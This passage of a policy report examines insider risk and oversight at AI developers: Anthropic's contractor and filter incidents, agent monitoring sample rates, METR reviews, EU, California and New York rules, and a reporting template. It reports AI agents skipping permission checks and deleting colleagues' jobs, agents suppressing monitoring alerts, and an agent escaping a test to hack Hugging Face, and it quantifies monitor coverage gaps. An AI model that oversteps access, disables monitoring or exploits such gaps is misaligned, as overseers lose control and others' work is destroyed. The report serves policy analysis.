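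A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models, and used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this access was possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

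Anthropic learned of the problem in April from an outside tip; its own monitoring had not flagged it. The company contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain weights or customer data. The flaw was on a vendor's side, where controls on Anthropic's own laptops and logins could do little.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported a similar case on 23 April. A group that included a contractor had gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor and was still using it. The group had guessed the model's location using information that hackers took from Mercor, an AI training startup. This may be the same incident, but Fortune did not mention an API key, and neither Anthropic nor the press has publicly connected the two.

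In a longer-lasting problem on the data platforms, an internal setting disabled the filters against biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic from human feedback vendors, which came from about 50,000 people. The setting also disabled the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The incident is worrying for insider risk because an insider could disable a control and its log in the same way on purpose, and nobody noticed this case for eleven months.

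These contractors may also pose a tampering risk, because companies often use human feedback in post-training. They produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 per contractor, which is more than ten times the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. The comparison is loose, since that study concerned pretraining and nobody has shown that one contractor could plant a backdoor through feedback. Still, outside vendors vetted the contractors, and in February Anthropic had not considered the platforms a source of risk.

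In another incident, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out because the jobs disappeared.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. An employee who wanted to destroy colleagues' work could have given an agent the same access and called the result an accident. Requiring a second approval for very large deletions would help against both accidents and sabotage, as it would have in the deletion of 89 terabytes in Beijing.

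### Monitoring the agents that staff use

Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents in part by having other Claude models read samples of their work. In August, one of these monitors covered 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which AI used tools. If the monitor samples each action independently, the chance that it reads at least one of ten harmful actions is about 94% at the higher rate and about 2% at the lower one. It could still fail to recognize a sampled action as harmful. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of advanced agents.

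People read very little of this material. In February, the main monitor produced about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. By August, people were reviewing about 50 cases a week.

Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch misbehaving AI, so it may work less well against staff. It could miss an agent that follows a malicious researcher's instructions, because the agent is doing what its user wants. It would not cover a researcher who edits the files by hand. In tests, the February monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but the attackers were AI models rather than staff.

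### What Anthropic redacts, and what METR saw

The public documents omit some of the most relevant details. In the February report, part of the note on the two-person rule is redacted and one entire appendix is blank. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls for weights without saying which six. It also withheld descriptions of simple ways to disable its monitoring of AI agents.

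Anthropic mostly explains these redactions as public safety measures, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers. The redactions protect less against insiders, because the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to share the full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and every full-time employee can read the unredacted roadmap. A malicious employee could therefore learn which controls are weak. Wide internal access is probably still worth that risk, because it lets honest employees object if the public version is misleading.

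*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the roadmap and Risk Reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers can partly remedy this by reading the redacted text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done so more than once. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for a review published in March (METR 2026). A METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

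METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which AI models pursue harmful goals of their own, was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." METR also wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

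METR was reviewing the risk from AI models, not how well Anthropic monitors its staff. Its review is still relevant to staff monitoring where researchers work through AI agents, because a gap in the agents' records also hides the researchers' instructions. Most public information about the controls on staff, including the two-person rule and the search for malicious insiders, still comes from Anthropic itself.

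## What other developers disclose and what the law requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a frontier safety policy, a document in which an AI company describes how it will manage severe risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

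METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights; the exception is the policy of the South Korean company Naver. None of the nine elements concerns the integrity of training data, code or graders. METR chose elements that many policies share, so its comparison could miss a rule about datasets that only one company has. But if such rules were common, METR would probably have included them as an element.

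### Six companies and their frameworks

The table gives the versions that METR listed in December 2025, and some companies may have revised theirs since. A company may also do much more than it publishes.

| Developer | Framework | What it commits to or recommends | Main concern | EU code's security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Safeguards that withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders | Misuse in general | Signed |
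| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Security levels like RAND's, which rise with the model's abilities | Theft | Signed |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Only a core research team has access to a high-risk model | Theft | Not on the list |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Security that stops a motivated thief who has no state behind them | Theft | Signed |
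| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Protection of high-risk models against most criminal groups and insiders | Theft | Signed |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | No unauthorized access to the weights or guardrails of a model with critical capabilities | Theft and removal of guardrails | Signed |

No Chinese company is among METR's twelve, although the Beijing developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments.

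Microsoft makes the clearest commitment on insiders. Google DeepMind recommends a security level like RAND's SL2 for models that give dangerous help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and one like SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a model could be dangerous enough to need extra security under Google's framework without needing any specific protection from Google's own staff.

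Press reports give some details that companies don't disclose. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. Staff could discuss some projects only with colleagues who worked on them. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms.

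These measures mostly protect against theft. Restricting access to a project also limits who can tamper with it, and might have kept Tian Keyu out of the meetings where ByteDance staff discussed the crashes he was causing. But it leaves fewer colleagues who could notice tampering by a member of the project.

Reports of failures can be more informative than lists of controls. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An employee with the same permissions could presumably have done the same.

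### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to give the models adequate cybersecurity. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including Anthropic, that signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

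The code's security chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires each company to set a goal stating which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders. The code doesn't specify how skilled an insider the company must plan for, so Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" is not obviously a breach.

Appendix 4.4 deals with insider threats, and treats AI models as possible insiders too. It has four objectives, each with one measure:

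| Objective | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out people who seek a job in order to do harm | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might get, read or write access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them | People who can change data or graders but not weights |
| Make staff aware of the risk | Training in how to recognize and report insider threats | Whether staff will report a colleague |
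| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems | Human insiders |
| Reduce sabotage of training and use | Checks of training data for signs of tampering | How thorough the checks must be, and any checks on code, settings and checkpoints |

The fourth measure is the most relevant to researchers with write access to the training pipeline, but it is less than a line long, so a company that ran a simple spam filter over its data could claim to have looked for tampering. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that any available detector reliably finds data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker, so even a conscientious company might miss it.

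The first measure is aimed at infiltrators, but Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining. The appendix doesn't call for companies to repeat the background check.

Under other parts of Appendix 4, companies should keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, limit how many people have direct access to them, and check at least every six months who is authorized. By comparison, US nuclear plants renew their access lists for vital areas every 31 days. Companies should also carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing," which the code doesn't define. Making a harmless unapproved change to a dataset would be better than tempting employees with a chance to steal something, because it tests the system without trying to trap anybody.

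Appendix 4 does not include a two-person rule. A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as its models become more capable. This flexibility is sensible, because a company with good provenance records and a second approver for every dataset change has less need to search its data for poisoned examples.

One exemption, which is harder to defend, lifts the whole security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model for free, but much less sense for tampering. An attacker could still have good reason to put a backdoor in a cheap, older model that answers customers at thousands of companies, even if more capable models are easy to get.

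Signatories must describe all their security measures, and justify any substitutes, in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office may allow 15 more business days, and signatories must normally update it every six months for their most capable models. They can redact only what national security law requires. For the public, they publish only summaries, where these are needed to manage the risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken security.

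### Enforcement in the EU so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with companies as the office's first choice.

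The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the main question about security was how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in French). She did not name the companies that received requests, and said some developers got none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

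By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The enforcement reported up to early December concerns theft and hacking by AI agents, and no public case has tested what Appendix 4.4 requires of a company that finds a saboteur on its staff.

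The AI Office may also be too small to test it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 relies on companies to set their own rules. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

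This provision mentions both insiders and tampering, which most of the companies' own commitments do not. But it covers only the weights, so a company can comply without saying who may edit a dataset. It also sets no minimum, so a company could write that it relies on logs alone, and the law would only hold it to keeping logs. This rewards vagueness, because a company that promises two approvers for every change takes on a duty that a vaguer competitor avoids.

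*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, defends its general approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. The state already relies on companies to design their own insider controls, but most of the verification has yet to happen.

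Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

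The duty to report incidents is narrow. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorized modification of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that catches an engineer planting a backdoor, fires the engineer and restores the old checkpoint would normally not have to report it. None of the four public incidents at ByteDance, xAI and the unnamed Beijing company would have qualified either. To learn how often insiders tamper with models, regulators need reports of failed attempts.

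California's SB 53 had a similar gap for AI agents. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The law did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A month after announcing the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

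Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta alleges that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive. He wants a court to order changes and take away the profits. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

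The suit is about AI agents, but its deception claim could also matter for controls on staff. If a company advertises a two-person rule but lets managers skip it, the same argument might apply. That risk is a reason for companies to describe their controls accurately, but their lawyers may respond to it by recommending that they disclose as little as possible.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text as SB 53, including the parts on internal use. The governor signed it in December 2025, and after later amendments it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. That regulator has long supervised banks, whose controls on traders have the same purpose as monitoring researchers with privileged access. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*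 (2026), Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind.

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Provide adequate security; signatories follow Appendix 4 or an equivalent | Follow the framework they published | Follow the framework they published |
| What they must describe | All security measures, including those against insiders, to the AI Office | How they protect unreleased weights, to the public; risks from internal use, to the state | Much the same as in California |
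| What they may withhold | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation | Much the same as in California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Of the three laws, only the EU's comes with a list of insider controls. But to impose a fine, a regulator must be able to tell good controls from bad ones, and all three laws rely heavily on what companies write about themselves.

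### A template for reporting on insiders

None of these laws specifies what a useful report on insiders should contain. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney and four coauthors propose a template that would satisfy all three. It divides the evidence the way a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity:

| Factor | Question | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
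| Means | Could an insider do serious harm with the company's internal models? | How much more help these models give with weapons or hacking than public ones do; whether they refuse harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Is anyone inclined to? | Background checks for high-risk jobs; violations of security rules, deliberate or not; how the company handles people it flags, and how many it flags |
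| Opportunity | Could they do it without anyone noticing? | How many people have each level of access; logging and monitoring; approval rules; tests that simulate an insider; past breaches and the response |

The report should also explain what staff learn about coercion and where they can get confidential help if someone is pressuring them. Criminals can force staff to help them, as the kidnapping behind the Northern Bank robbery showed.

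A company would file a new report every three months, or within 14 days if its argument for safety stopped holding, for example after a serious and unexpected breach. It would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions. It would also have to explain anything it left out, so that a regulator could tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

The template fits theft and misuse better than tampering. It measures an insider's means by how much a powerful model would help them build a weapon or hack a power grid, but an insider who wants to plant a backdoor needs only write access to the dataset. The template's examples of access levels are permission to query a model, to fine-tune it and to access its weights. A company should add a level for people who can change the data, graders or settings of a model headed for release, and report how many of them can make those changes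 without a second person's approval.

A low count of flagged employees may also mean only that a company isn't looking, though the template treats it as evidence of safety. A company that runs an anomaly detector will flag many innocent people, so a regulator that rewards low counts will encourage companies not to look. Results from planted tests, in which a company makes harmless unapproved changes to see whether its controls catch them, would be much better evidence. If the controls catch 17 of 20 such changes in a year, the regulator learns something about how well they work.

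### Who should see the reports

The template would have companies put most details of who gets access, and how they monitor and vet those people, in a confidential annex for regulators. Publishing these details could help a malicious insider, and companies rarely publish the results of simulated attacks for the same reason.

This argument is plainly right for some information. Suppose a company reads a random 2% of the changes to its datasets. An insider who knows the rate can work out that ten malicious changes have an 82% chance of all going unread, while one who doesn't know it has to guess. But the secret protects the company only until somebody learns it. If the company read 50% of the changes, the insider's chance would be 0.1%, whether or not the company had published the rate.

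The argument against secrecy is that the public can't check controls it can't see. Insiders are also the people most likely to know the controls already, because they work under them, and at Anthropic many of them can read the full risk reports. Secrecy therefore hides weaknesses from customers, journalists and outside researchers more reliably than from the insiders it is meant to stop.

Confidential reports also need a reader with the time and knowledge to challenge them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their template is only as good as the regulator's ability to assess what it receives. People who can make that assessment are in demand. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

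In its reviews of Anthropic, METR thought less of the company's monitoring after reading what the public version left out. A redacted report can therefore give the public too favorable an impression. Someone who reads the full version in confidence can correct that impression if they are free to publish an opinion, but a regulator that files the confidential annex without comment does not correct it.

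Whether a control still works when the insider knows about it is a better dividing line than "insider information". A two-person rule still works because a colleague must approve the change either way, but a secret test document in a data filter stops working once the insider knows about it.

| Information | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether changes to release data, graders and checkpoints need a second person | The public | The rule works even if everyone knows it |
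| How many people can make such changes alone | The public, as a range | An exact small number would help a spy agency choose whom to recruit |
| Confirmed cases of tampering, and how the company found them | The regulator at once, the public after the company has fixed the weakness | Other companies can learn from them |
| Results of simulated insider attacks | The regulator and an outside reviewer, who publishes an overall judgment | The details show what works |
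| Alert thresholds, secret test documents and known blind spots | The regulator and reviewer only | They would tell an insider how to avoid detection |

Reports of individual cases can also identify the person involved. If a company has five people on its grader team and announces that it dismissed one for breaking a security rule, people in the field, including future employers, will soon know who it was. The company could report the weakness without naming the team, or wait and report several cases together.
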